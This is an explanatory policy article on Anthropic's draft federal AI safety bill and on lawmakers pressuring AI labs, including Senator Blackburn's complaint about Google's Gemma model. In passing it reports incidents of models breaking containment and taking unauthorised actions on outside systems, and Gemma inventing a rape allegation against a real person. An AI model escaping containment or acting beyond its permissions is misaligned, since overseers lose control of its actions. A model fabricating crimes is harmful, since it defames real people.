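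### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft federal AI safety bill. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had wanted to see its published proposals written as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. thezvi reproduces his defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

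Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes the bill's main provisions. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) and Wiblin criticise them. The table lists their objections alongside Cimino's answers.

| Provision | Objection | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The government may block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, arising from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of control | Smaller disasters and other harms, such as fraud, fall outside it | The figures come from California law, but it is probably time to reconsider them |
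| The Commerce Department must get an order from a federal court in Washington | An order would expire after 45 days, and officials would have to prove that nothing milder would work | The power to halt a model is open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard |
| Federal rules replace state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | This would undo much of the California, New York and Illinois laws | States would keep their rules on children, whistleblowers and liability, and the company will revise the text |

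The draft also had stronger provisions than one would expect from a company trying to avoid regulation. According to Cimino, a court could halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release, and labs would have to report any model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. He presented these as adjustments after the summer's incidents. In August, Casar and Doris Matsui had asked both labs how often they reported such events to the government. Their letters may have helped put the subject on the agenda, but the incidents alone are enough to explain it.

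On a favourable reading, Anthropic wants sound rules and is willing to be bound by them. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company's June 2026 proposals included penalties based on global revenue and would have applied mainly to Anthropic and its largest competitors. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other labs had offered.

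Critics think Anthropic wanted a weak federal law that would override stronger state ones. thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the company was seeking such a law in the last weeks of a Republican Congress. Bullock also found Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in some respects, particularly the government's powers to write new rules and shut down a model in an emergency. The draft is in tension with Anthropic's past positions. In 2025 the company lobbied against a federal bill to override state AI laws, according to Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*. In June 2026 it said that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law".

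Fear of the White House explains part of the draft. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock and Wiblin accept that a lab treated this way might reasonably want a judge to check the government's shutdown power.

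But this fear doesn't justify taking power from the states. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general ask the same court to halt a model, so that safety would not depend on one federal official. The limits on the Commerce Department are therefore easier to defend than the override of state laws. That override would have freed Anthropic from some obligations no matter who was president.

### Pressure over what models say

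Legislators can also use an inquiry to push a lab towards their own politics. In late October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive after the company's Gemma model invented a rape allegation against her. She called this defamation and part of a pattern of bias against conservatives, and told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, though developers could still get it elsewhere. Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer factual questions from the public.

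Google acted faster than OpenAI or Anthropic did on most of what House members requested in August 2026, but it conceded little. Blackburn's complaint was also legitimate, because a model that invents crimes is unreliable whether or not it is politically biased. She could have asked ordinary safety questions, such as how often Gemma does this to real people and whether Google had tested for it before release. Casar's request for a count of unauthorised actions was a similar question.

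The accusation of bias is different because it concerns which views a model favours. A lab can investigate it fairly by comparing the model's errors about politicians of both parties. But the lab could also placate a senator by making the model favour her party, and outsiders might not notice.

The Constitution limits how officials can pressure companies. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressured insurers to drop it as a customer, partly by offering to overlook the insurers' violations. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. It held that officials may criticise views and try to persuade others, but may not coerce private companies in order to punish or suppress those views.

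In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), a federal appeals court considered a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Amazon to stop promoting Covid misinformation and singled out one book. The court found that she had probably not coerced the company, partly because she could not punish it on her own. By that reasoning, a demand from a committee chair with subpoena power is more likely to count as coercion.

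Gibson Dunn's *Congressional Investigations in the 119th Congress* (2025) suggests that a company could argue that an investigation is retaliation for its speech, using legislators' public statements as evidence. This would be hard to win against a committee, since courts rarely look into members' motives. Courts have also not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

A lab may give in without testing any of this in court if it fears the legislator's allies in the executive branch. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can cause a company to lose government business. No member of Congress could have done that alone, but a lab that receives a letter from a member of the president's party may worry that the administration could do the same to it.
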